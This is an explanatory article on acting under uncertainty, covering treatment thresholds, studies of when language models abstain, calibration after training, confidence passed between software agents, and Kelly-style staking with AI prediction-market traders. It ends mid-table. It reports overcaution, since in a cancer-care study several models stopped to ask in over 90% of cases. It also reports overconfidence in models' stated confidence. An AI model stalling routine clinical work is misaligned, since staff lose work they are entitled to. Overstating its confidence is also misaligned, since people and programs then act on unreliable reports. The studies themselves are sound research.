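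The threshold has to come from how bad each kind of error would be, and researchers often have to guess at it. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tested thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The researchers wanted values above the usual rate of bleeding after the operation, 0.8% to 3.5%, but below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. The threshold could be lower than the usual rate, though, because a cheap and harmless enough precaution would be worth giving to every patient. Testing a range at least shows whether the choice matters. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma* treats a model as useful only at thresholds where using it does better than both treating everyone and treating no one.

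### Whether language models act on their own doubts

The same arithmetic applies to a language model that can either answer a question or abstain. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and about 99% for a penalty of 100.

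Most benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers, so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this encourages models to state falsehoods confidently, and they propose including the penalty in the question. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive and does not ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. A model has to estimate that chance, compare it with the threshold and act on the comparison.

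In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to answer questions with a confidence level or abstain. They told the models the scoring rule and varied the penalty for a wrong answer up to 100. The models abstained about as rarely at high penalties as at low ones, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models' choices at penalties of 10 or more matched their stated confidence only 12% to 62% of the time.

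Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, counting an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough. All ten models scored better, but none reached 0, the score for always abstaining. GPT-4.1-mini improved from −0.85 to −0.17, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Its stated confidence typically differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points, so it was also badly overconfident. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, provides better evidence that models separately fail to act on their confidence. GPT-5-nano's confidence was off by only about 9 points on these questions, and when the researchers applied the threshold for it, its average score rose from 0.16 to 0.26.

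Other experiments found the same insensitivity. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and GPQA, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong.

The earlier paper *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models have difficulty combining the steps. The researchers gave six models GPQA questions on which a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the question with a plain gamble at the same odds, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. Using separate calls to answer, estimate confidence and weigh the stakes also helped. With a penalty of 8 for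 a wrong answer, this raised the average GPQA score from −3.47 to −1.31, still far worse than refusing every question.

Models can also abstain more often for reasons unrelated to the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models with prompts that stated the threshold directly. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a 75% threshold. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to the threshold when the prompt also gave the probability that an answer was right. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

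Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reported contrary results when they altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with confidence. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed confidence down hardest and 7.0% when they pushed it up hardest, which is good evidence that confidence affects the decision. They also told GPT-4o to abstain below a stated level of confidence, and it abstained more as that level rose. But it was much too cautious, abstaining half the time at a threshold of only 46% when its confidence was 80%. Gemma largely ignored the same instruction until the researchers rewrote it 20 ways and picked the version that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. Models can therefore use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but users can't rely on them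 to apply a stated threshold correctly.

The strongest models in these experiments seem to adjust to the threshold in the right direction but still make poor decisions about when to answer. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored below a model that always abstained.

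An obvious remedy is to apply the threshold in ordinary software outside the model, but this needs a trustworthy probability. A model's stated confidence may be a poor choice. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that, in eight models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Moon instead used the probability that each model assigned to its answer being correct, adjusted to match the model's actual accuracy. With this external rule, the small models answered 46% of questions at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when the adjustment was based on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the rule sometimes did worse than always abstaining. Anyone using this approach should therefore calibrate it on cases like those the system will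 face.

### Too ready and too cautious in cancer care

In clinical decisions, a model can do more than answer or abstain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine models 2,005 decisions about cancer care, 1,586 of them based on American treatment guidelines and 419 on published cases of colorectal cancer. On the guideline questions, a model could go ahead with a treatment, send the patient to another part of the guideline, or stop and ask for information. A fixed program scored the responses, and oncologists agreed with 93% of the scores they checked.

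GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were much readier to act than the other seven models. They went ahead or redirected the patient in 27% and 33% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the others. Each also made dangerous mistakes in about 21% of the guideline questions, either acting when it should have stopped or choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible, compared with 4% to 8% for the other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest score on the guideline questions, at 16% correct, while its more cautious predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 23%.

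The cautious models more often had the opposite problem, where the correct next step appeared in their reasoning but their final decision did not follow it. The rate ranged from 3.1% to 9.1% of cases across models and was highest for Qwen 3.6-Plus, one of the cautious models. Typically, the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model named the right one but then requested more information.

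These figures probably overstate the knowing-doing gap, because a model can list the right treatment among three possibilities without having concluded that it is right. It is also unclear how often the models should have committed to a treatment. Zhang and colleagues count 84% of the guideline questions as ones where the model should ask for information before acting. These include 920 questions with several permitted treatments, which they elsewhere describe as requiring a choice between those treatments. If asking was correct, some of the models that declined to commit were right to do so, but asked for the wrong information.

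### Acting, asking, waiting or handing over

Asking for information is worthwhile when the answer could change the decision and a wrong decision would be harmful enough. In Bontempi's problem above, a missed illness does 10 units of harm and a needless treatment does 1, so the threshold for treatment is about 9%. Suppose a perfectly reliable test is also available, and its delay, discomfort and use of staff time together count as 0.5 units of harm.

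| Risk of illness | Expected harm if untreated | Expected harm if treated | Cost of testing first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Leave untreated |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Test |
| 60% | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Treat |

With these numbers, testing is best when the risk is between 5% and 50%. Below that range the patient is probably well enough to leave alone, and above it the doctor should treat at once. The test is most valuable near the 9% threshold, where the choice between treating and not treating is closest. Even there it saves only about 0.91 units, so a test with drawbacks greater than that would never be worthwhile. For the same reason, a model used to choose between two cancer treatments should recommend a gene test if the result would rule one of them out. If both would suit the patient about equally well whatever the result, it should recommend one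 without the test.

Waiting is like asking, except that the information comes without a request and the drawback is delay. It made sense for the concert organiser because tomorrow's forecast would resolve the uncertainty and there would still be time to cancel.

Handing the decision to someone else makes sense when their better judgement would prevent more harm than the referral adds. Suppose no test is available for the patient at 20% risk, but a specialist would reach the wrong conclusion only 10% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. The specialist's decision has an expected harm of 0.28 units, compared with 0.8 for treating straight away. Referral is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 0.52 units of harm.

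A system can also hand a question over to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles, each model with a different penalty for wrong answers. They gave each puzzle to the most cautious model first, and if it abstained, the puzzle went to the next most cautious one. This method solved 88.1% of the puzzles, with an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle.

But a system can abstain or ask questions too often. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics with a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, from 11.4% with no penalty. Correct answers also fell, from about 89% to 63%, because the model abstained on a third of the problems. The cautious version is better only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. In the cancer study, seven of the nine models stopped to ask in more than 90%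 of cases. Even if most of the questions were reasonable, staff at a hospital using one of these models would have to answer them for nearly every case.

Most of these experiments score abstention as zero, which ignores the work it leaves for a person. If each abstention instead loses k points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right is above (λ − k)/(1 + λ). With a penalty of λ = 3 for a wrong answer, the threshold is 75% when abstaining loses no points and 50% when it loses 1 point.

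## Passing a probability on without losing what it says

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error would be for whoever acts on the result, but many systems apply their own threshold before passing the result on. A 30% risk of failure becomes an amber light, a confident sentence in a report or a database field that reads "status: OK". The next person or system to use it treats it as fact, because nothing in it shows how likely it is to be wrong.

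Suppose two factories each have 1,000 pumps, and a well-calibrated model estimates each pump's risk of breaking down this month. In each factory, 700 pumps have a 2% risk, 200 have a 30% risk and 100 have a 70% risk. A breakdown costs £100, and servicing the pump prevents it. Servicing costs £10 at factory A and £60 at factory B, which has to stop its production line to do it. The threshold above which servicing saves money on average is therefore a 10% risk at A and a 60% risk at B.

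If factory A receives the probabilities, it services the 300 riskier pumps for £3,000 and expects 14 breakdowns among the rest, for a total expected cost of £4,400. If it receives only a flag for pumps above 50%, it services 100 pumps for £1,000 and expects 74 breakdowns, for a total of £8,400. Servicing the unflagged pumps as well would cost even more, because their average risk is only 8%. Factory B services the same 100 pumps either way.

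| What the factory receives | Expected cost, A | Expected cost, B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | £4,400 | £13,400 |
| A flag set at 50% | £8,400 | £13,400 |
| A flag set at 20% | £4,400 | £14,400 |

No single threshold for the flag gives both factories their lowest cost. Lowering it to 20% helps factory A but makes the flag useless to factory B. The flagged pumps then have an average failure risk of 43%, so B does best to ignore the flag and let pumps fail. Acting on the flag would cost B £19,400.

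Three colours would be enough for both factories here, because these pumps have only three levels of risk. In practice, risks vary continuously. If amber means 10% to 50%, a factory with a threshold of 30% cannot tell whether an amber pump is worth servicing.

### What readers take a model's confidence to be

When a language model writes a fluent sentence, it can leave out the probability behind its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the difference between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence in it. They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned internally to its answers, which users don't normally see. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

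The study's 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. One group read the models' ordinary explanations, while the others read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and varied in length.

The researchers scored the models and the readers on *calibration error*. They grouped answers by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the differences.

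| Calibration error, in percentage points | Model | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |

Readers of the ordinary explanations were also barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

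Matching the wording to the model's confidence raised the readers' AUCs to between 0.65 and 0.69. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence, so nobody in the study used a system that did the matching. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. For GPT-3.5, the average error across all the cut-offs they tried was 20.3 points, which is still better than 26.4.

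The matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right less often than the model was. They could see that an answer was doubtful but had no better one. A reader who could look the answer up or ask a specialist might have benefited more. The models are also old, so these gaps may be a different size in current ones.

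### How further training changes calibration

Better wording helps only if the model's own probability is reliable. A *base model*, trained only to predict text, tends to be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and earn rewards, which often makes it overconfident.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this further training. On multiple-choice exam questions, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but calibration error rose from 6 to 22 percentage points. Most of the increase in calibration error came from the training, and the chat format people normally use with these models added about 3 points.

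The models also overrated answers that appeared to be their own. The researchers showed each model an answer, either as its own earlier reply or as part of a user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence in the same answers was 16 to 27 points higher when they appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. Developers who ask a model to rate its work before passing it on could therefore present the work as somebody else's, without retraining the model.

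*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a similar decline when it measured confidence in the meaning of an answer instead of its exact words. Base models were well calibrated on this measure, but step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning for instruction-following both broke the calibration.

How much training damages a model's calibration depends on what it rewards. If a model earns a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, its stated confidence doesn't affect its reward, so training does nothing to correct that confidence. A Brier-type reward also deducts the Brier score of the stated confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time then loses 0.24 points on average if it states 60%, and 0.33 if it states 90%, so it does best by stating its true chance of being right. In experiments with small models, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement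 learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, while Brier-type rewards produced well-calibrated ones.

Later training can also partly restore calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a small model already trained with reinforcement learning and trained copies of it in different ways on the same data. Calibration error was 3.4 points after training on correct examples, compared with 13.5 points after more reinforcement learning.

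Larger models have been overconfident too, at least on very hard questions. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces benchmark results that Scale AI published in February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly with an error of 46 points. Wrong official answers may exaggerate these calibration errors, because a model that confidently gives the right answer is then marked wrong and looks overconfident. One investigation suggested that about 30% of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

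### Doubt in chains of software agents

Overconfidence does more harm when one program's answer becomes another's starting point. If a task has three independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, all three are right only 73% of the time (0.9³). But if each step passes on its result as certain, nothing lowers the last step's reported confidence below 90%. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) warns that methods for measuring uncertainty in a single answer miss this problem because they ignore errors carried over from earlier steps.

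Passing on the overall 73% would be better, but the separate probabilities are more useful because they show which step to check. Three steps at 90% have a 73% chance of all being right, and so do three steps at 99%, 99% and 74%. Checking and correcting one of the 90% steps would raise that chance only to 81%, while doing the same for the 74% step would raise it to 98%.

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "confidence laundering" to describe how a doubtful decision becomes a search query or database entry that the next program uses as if it were reliable. For example, one agent might give its preferred search query a 95% chance of being the best choice, while another gives the same query 36% and two alternatives 34% and 30%. Both agents send the same query, so nobody can recover the difference in confidence from its text.

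The researchers tested how much information about a model's uncertainty is passed on in different formats. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each question 20 times with the help of a web search. If its answers varied widely in meaning, the researchers labelled the question uncertain. A second program then predicted that label. Its AUC was 0.62 when it received only the answer, 0.67 when a confidence score was added, 0.79 when a written description of the uncertainty replaced the score, and 0.87 with data from the model's internal activity.

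This does not show that a single number is too little to pass on. The label came from a single number, the spread of the 20 answers, so passing on that number would have let the second program predict the label perfectly. The experiment also measured only whether doubt could be detected, not whether detecting it improved the answers. Internal activity is also awkward to pass on, since people can't read it and many commercial models don't expose it.

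Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, did measure the final answers. One agent searched for evidence, answered part of a question, and reported its answer with a probability. A second agent used that report to answer the whole question. The researchers trained the agents to answer correctly and to give well-calibrated probabilities. During training, they also gave extra weight to the parts of the second agent's output that depended most on the first agent's probability.

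| System | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 50.5% |
| Two agents, trained without passing on a probability | 47.5% |
| Two agents, trained to pass on and use a probability | 59.0% |
| The same trained agents, with the probability hidden | 50.0% |
| The same trained agents, with a random number instead | 49.3% |

When the probability was low, the second agent searched more. The fall from 59.0% to 50.0% when the researchers removed the probability shows that the agent relied on it. But the fall probably overstates how useful the probability was, because they had trained the agent to use it. The comparison with 47.5% is fairer in that respect, though the two systems also differed in their training.

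Passing on a badly calibrated probability can be worse than passing on none. In a version with two first-stage agents, the system scored 61.5% with the full training and 51.8% without the part of training that directly corrected the probabilities. A system that passed on no probabilities scored 54.8%.

The method also worked in longer chains, though less well. On questions that needed four agents in a row, it answered 20% correctly, compared with 17% for agents trained without confidence. Its Brier score was 0.17, compared with 0.67 for those agents, but because accuracy was so low, giving every answer a 20% chance would have scored slightly better, at 0.16. The system's probabilities still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.76.

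If an agent reports a probability for only one answer, the next agent often has too little information to revise that answer. Suppose the first agent reports with 60% confidence that a part came from supplier X, and the next agent finds proof that it did not. The report doesn't show which other supplier is likely. If the first agent had also put 35% on supplier Y and 5% on supplier Z, the next agent could rule out X and raise Y to 88% (35/40).

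*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. The system passes on several candidate answers with their weights and some of the model's internal data, and a trained component adjusts the weights as new evidence arrives. It gave better answers than four other methods in all eight combinations of two models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. On yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark, for instance, it scored 0.83 with Qwen3-8B, while the best alternative scored 0.79. The system can reweight only the candidates it started with, although it can reserve some probability for "none of these".

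An agent also needs to estimate whether the whole task will succeed, because it may be sure that its next step is correct and still be heading for failure. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent's confidence at each step against the final result of the task. In simulated household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

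Without such training, an agent's stated confidence may be of little use. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models on decisions that included when to escalate a case. Their average stated confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and was almost the same for right and wrong decisions. A rule that used only this confidence did not change any model's actions. Rules based on the state of the workflow did about as well without the confidence as with it, and for one model they did better without it.

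### Giving a set of likely answers

A system whose probabilities are unreliable could instead give a set of answers that probably includes the right one. The usual method is *conformal prediction*. Developers take past cases with known answers and look up the probability the model gave to the right answer in each. They then choose a cut-off that at least 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off. If new cases resemble the past ones, the set includes the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model is badly calibrated.

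But a set does not show which of its members is most likely, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. With a cut-off of 70%, the sets would include the true outcome for only 89.6% of the factories' pumps, so the method has to lower the cut-off to 30%. The pumps at 2% risk then get the set "won't fail", and those at 30% and 70% both get "may fail or may not". These sets give the same information as the 20% flag, so factory A pays £4,400 and factory B pays £14,400.

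Sets are more useful when there are many possible answers and the user can check them. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users: an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is in the set, and a guesser who picks a member at random. Suppose a model's top answer is right 60% of the time, and a set of four answers includes the right one 90% of the time. With the set, the expert is right 90% of the time, but the guesser is right only 22.5% of the time and would do much better taking the top answer. Real users are presumably somewhere in between. Adding a reasonably accurate probability to each member would help both.

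### What a hand-over record should contain

A good record lets the next person or program apply its own threshold and revise the judgement when something changes. Here is what one might contain for a hospital patient, with invented figures:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Probability of a defined event | 30% risk of acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Among past patients given about 30%, 28% had one. |
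| Time | Forecast made at 06:10 from blood taken at 05:00. Recalculate by noon. |
| Evidence | Creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, rose between two tests. Nobody recorded urine output. |
| What would change it | A normal creatinine result at noon would lower the risk to 10%. Very low urine output would raise it to 60%. |

The time a forecast was made matters because one that was accurate at dawn may be badly wrong by the afternoon. If a program copies the 30% into another record without that time, an old forecast will look new.

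Passing on the evidence behind a probability lets the recipient avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition before testing, and two agents each report 70% afterwards. The combined probability is 84% if they used independent tests, but still 70% if both relied on the same blood test. A program that receives only the two percentages cannot determine which figure is right.

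The last part of the record shows which check is worth making. Shi and colleagues argue in their paper on confidence laundering that different kinds of doubt need different responses, such as asking the user about an ambiguous request or searching again when evidence is thin. A low probability alone doesn't show which kind of doubt is present. Fan and colleagues' results support passing on a trained probability, but their study did not test a full record like this one, and every extra field takes time to fill in and read. For routine, low-stakes steps, the probability and time fields may be enough.

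### If people misread probabilities

Steyvers and colleagues give some support to the objection that a plain flag is safer than a probability because people misread probabilities. Their participants were poor judges of when a model was right. But the experiment did not test how well people use numerical probabilities. The ordinary explanations did not include the model's probability, and when the wording expressed doubt, participants' confidence fell, as it should have.

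A system can also keep the probability in its records and turn it into a flag only at the last step, using the threshold of the person who will see it. Factory A would get a flag set at 10% and factory B one set at 60%. Their expected costs would be £4,400 and £13,400, the same as if they had received the probabilities, and no mechanic would have to interpret a percentage.

This works less well when the person has information that the model lacks. Suppose a mechanic at factory B hears a noise that is five times as common in pumps about to fail as in other pumps. The noise raises a 30% risk of failure to 68%, so a pump at that risk should be serviced. It raises a 2% risk to only 9%, so a pump at that risk can wait. Neither pump has a flag, so the mechanic can't tell them apart without seeing the original probabilities or entering the noise into software that recalculates them.

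## Deciding how much to do: evidence from prediction markets and betting

A threshold is enough to decide whether to act, but many decisions also require choosing an amount. A mechanic only has to decide whether to service a pump, whereas an investor who correctly thinks a share is underpriced also has to decide how much to buy. Buying too much can ruin the investor even if the estimate was right, while buying too little forgoes profit.

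Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, are a good place to study how much to do in response to a forecast. The exchange records the price, the stake and the result, and an AI trader can record its forecast. The price is also a forecast, so researchers can compare the two to check whether the trader had information that the price didn't reflect. Researchers can also rerun the same forecasts with different stakes, because every contract's result becomes public, including those the trader never bought.

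### What a contract pays

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Arora and Malpani (2026) explain in *PredictionMarketBench* that traders can therefore read its price as a probability. A price of 60 cents means a chance of about 60%. If the true chance is 70%, someone who buys at 60 cents makes an average profit of 10 cents. Someone who thinks the event is less likely than the price implies can buy the opposite contract, which costs about 40 cents and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen.

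Trading costs reduce the profit. On Kalshi, a large American exchange, the fee for an immediate purchase is 7% × price × (1 − price), or about 1.7 cents at a price of 60 cents. The *spread*, the difference between the lowest price at which someone will sell and the highest at which someone will buy, is another cost. A large order uses up the cheapest offers, so the buyer pays more for the rest.

These costs add up for traders who trade often without being well informed. In Arora and Malpani's simulation of four events, GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now old language model, lost $111, while a program that traded at random lost $5. The random program lost less mainly because it traded only 83 contracts, compared with the model's 2,077.

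### The Kelly rule

When a bettor stakes a share of their money each time, gains and losses multiply, so a run of good bets can still end in a loss. John Kelly published a rule in 1956 for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run, assuming the bettor knows the true probability. For a contract with price q and true probability p, it is:

share of money to stake = (p − q) / (1 − q)

At a price of 60 cents and a probability of 70%, the share to stake is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Suppose someone starts with $1,000, makes 100 such bets and wins 70 of them. Staking 25% of the current total each time turns the $1,000 into about $8,670. Staking 50% leaves only $519, even though the bettor knew the probability exactly and every bet had a positive expected profit. At the higher stake, each loss halves the money and each win adds only a third.

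In practice nobody knows the true probability, and an overconfident forecast leads to stakes that are too large. Suppose the price is still 60 cents, the forecast is 75% and the true probability is 65%. The forecaster is right that the contract is underpriced but overestimates by how much. Many bettors allow for such errors by staking only a fraction of what the rule recommends, which is called *fractional Kelly*.

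| Stake | Share of money | $1,000 after 65 wins in 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 37.5% | $143 |
| Half Kelly | 18.75% | $1,475 |
| Quarter Kelly | 9.4% | $1,641 |
| Full Kelly, if the forecast had been exactly right | 12.5% | $1,698 |

Betting a quarter of the Kelly amount is equivalent to moving the forecast three quarters of the way back to the market price and then betting the full Kelly amount. Here the adjusted forecast is 63.75%, which happens to be close to the true probability of 65%. A better forecaster would need a smaller correction, so the right fraction depends on the forecaster's record.

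*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bill Benter, who used a computer model to bet on Hong Kong horse races, made two corrections of this kind. He blended the model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, and then staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

### When better forecasts guarantee a profit

A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can still lose money by staking badly. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out which stakes prevent this. Their result covers every *proper* scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is an example. Each such rule has a matching bet, whose expected profit is:

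expected profit = score advantage over the market + disagreement with the market − trading losses

For the Brier score, the matching bet on each outcome is 2 × (forecast − price) contracts, and a negative number means betting against that outcome. The score advantage is the market's expected Brier score minus the forecaster's, because lower scores are better. The disagreement term is the sum of the squared differences between forecast and price. Trading losses are the extra amount a trader pays because a large order pushes up the price.

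The disagreement term is never negative. If it is at least as large as the trading losses, a forecaster with a better expected score than the market makes a profit on average. This assumes the forecaster can still buy at the price used in the comparison, but an accurate trader who arrives late may not be able to.

Gu and colleagues' first example has three possible outcomes:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
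|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Market price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |

With several outcomes, a Kelly bettor can divide all their money among them in proportion to the forecast. A bettor with $1 then buys 0.8 contracts on A, 3.2 on B and 0.4 on C, for an expected payout of 72 cents and so an expected loss of 28 cents. A bettor using the bet matched to the Brier score instead sells 0.32 contracts on A, buys 0.44 on B and sells 0.12 on C. On average, they gain 22.4 cents on A, break even on B and lose 8.4 cents on C, for an expected profit of 14 cents. In the formula, 6.24 cents of this profit come from the forecast's score advantage over the market and 7.76 from its disagreement with the market.

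The forecaster and the market are both badly wrong here, because each gives at most 10% to an outcome with an 80% chance. The forecaster has the better Brier score but the worse *logarithmic score*, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. The logarithmic score averages −2.73 for the forecaster and −2.09 for the market, and higher is better.

As Grady and colleagues set out, a Kelly bettor's long-run growth before costs equals their advantage over the market on the logarithmic score. The example therefore shows that a forecaster who is better on one measure can lose by using stakes suited to another, not that the Kelly rule wastes an advantage on the logarithmic score.

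The formula also shows how a forecaster who is less accurate than the market can make money. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, the forecast is 90% and the true probability is 60%. The market price is closer to the true probability, so the forecaster's score advantage is −0.16, but the disagreement term is 0.32, so the matched bet has an expected profit of 16 cents. A bettor with a positive expected profit can still lose most of their money, though. Someone who followed the Kelly rule using that forecast would stake 80% of their money on each bet, and after six wins and four losses, $1,000 would become $54.

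Gu and colleagues also prove that the matching bet is essentially the only one with their guarantee. For a single yes-or-no contract, this result determines only which side to take, because any stake on the right side has a positive expected profit before costs. The size of the stake matters when someone bets on many contracts and is more accurate than the market on average but not on every contract.

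Suppose five contracts each cost 50 cents and pay $1 if an event happens. For one, the forecast and the true probability are both 80%. For each of the other four, the forecast is 55% and the true probability is 40%. The forecaster has a lower average squared error than the market but wrongly judges four of the five contracts to be underpriced. Buying two of each contract loses 20 cents on average. Spending the same $5 in proportion to the disagreement, with six of the first contract and one of each of the others, makes $1.40 on average.

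### Testing the stakes on AI forecasts

Gu and colleagues simulated trades using 94,453 forecasts of real events and the market prices at the time. The forecasts came from 18 entries, some of which used the same model with different prompts. Five entries had clearly better Brier scores than the market. For these five, the bet matched to the Brier score returned far more than equal bets or bets that favoured small disagreements.

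| Entry | Equal bets | Larger bets on small disagreements | Bets matched to the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | +8.6% | −0.3% | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +2.2% | −4.6% | +29.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt A | +2.0% | −2.0% | +27.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +4.3% | −1.8% | +26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +5.8% | +0.2% | +25.9% |

The score advantage accounted for less than half of each return on the matched bets. For Claude Fable 5, it contributed 12.3 of the 29 percentage points, and disagreement contributed the rest. Of the 13 entries that did not clearly beat the market's score, only one did clearly better with matched bets than with equal bets, and only one other made a clear profit with matched bets.

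Full Kelly staking lost everything for four of the five best entries. It gained about 1,250% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the uncertainty range is so wide that the figure means little. An error in the formula may explain some of the losses. Gu and colleagues calculate the stake by dividing the difference between forecast and price by (1 − price), whichever side the bettor takes. That is right for a bet that the event will happen, but for a bet against it, the divisor should be the price. With a price of 90 cents and a forecast of 70%, the formula as written gives a stake on "no" of 200% of the bettor's money, while the Kelly rule gives 22%. If their program used the written formula, the comparison exaggerates how badly Kelly betting does.

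Forecasters with the same average score can win or lose different amounts. Gu and colleagues created four sets of artificial forecasts whose Brier scores were all worse than the market's by the same margin. With matched bets, the losses ranged from 30% to 77%, depending on how often and how far the forecasts departed from the market price.

Gu and colleagues assumed in their simulations that trades had no effect on prices, so they also ran a small live trial on Kalshi. They gave $200 to an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro and let it trade for 26 days in April and May 2026. It updated its forecasts every two hours and adjusted its holdings towards the matched bet. It traded in 129 markets, paid $26 in fees and finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%.

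More than a quarter of the profit came from one market, on whether America's oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The government had announced a large release of oil, and the market price implied that the reserve would fall below that level. The agent noticed that the official count was taken at 7 a.m. on a Friday, too early to include any oil released under contracts awarded that day. It bought at 12 cents and sold at 87 cents the next day.

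Without its three best and three worst trades, the agent's return was 24%. The trial shows that the method can make a profit after fees and spreads, but it doesn't show that the stakes caused the profit, because no second agent traded the same forecasts with different stakes. One of the researchers, Nicole Kagan, works for Kalshi's research arm, and Kalshi earns fees when people trade.

### One set of forecasts, five results

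Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, did compare different stakes on the same forecasts. They had run a trading agent, Raven-Agent, on the exchange Polymarket and kept its probabilities, the prices and the times. They then replayed these records under five rules:

| Rule | Trades | Total staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract that looks cheap | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
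| Stakes in proportion to the disagreement with the price | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 where the disagreement is over five points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
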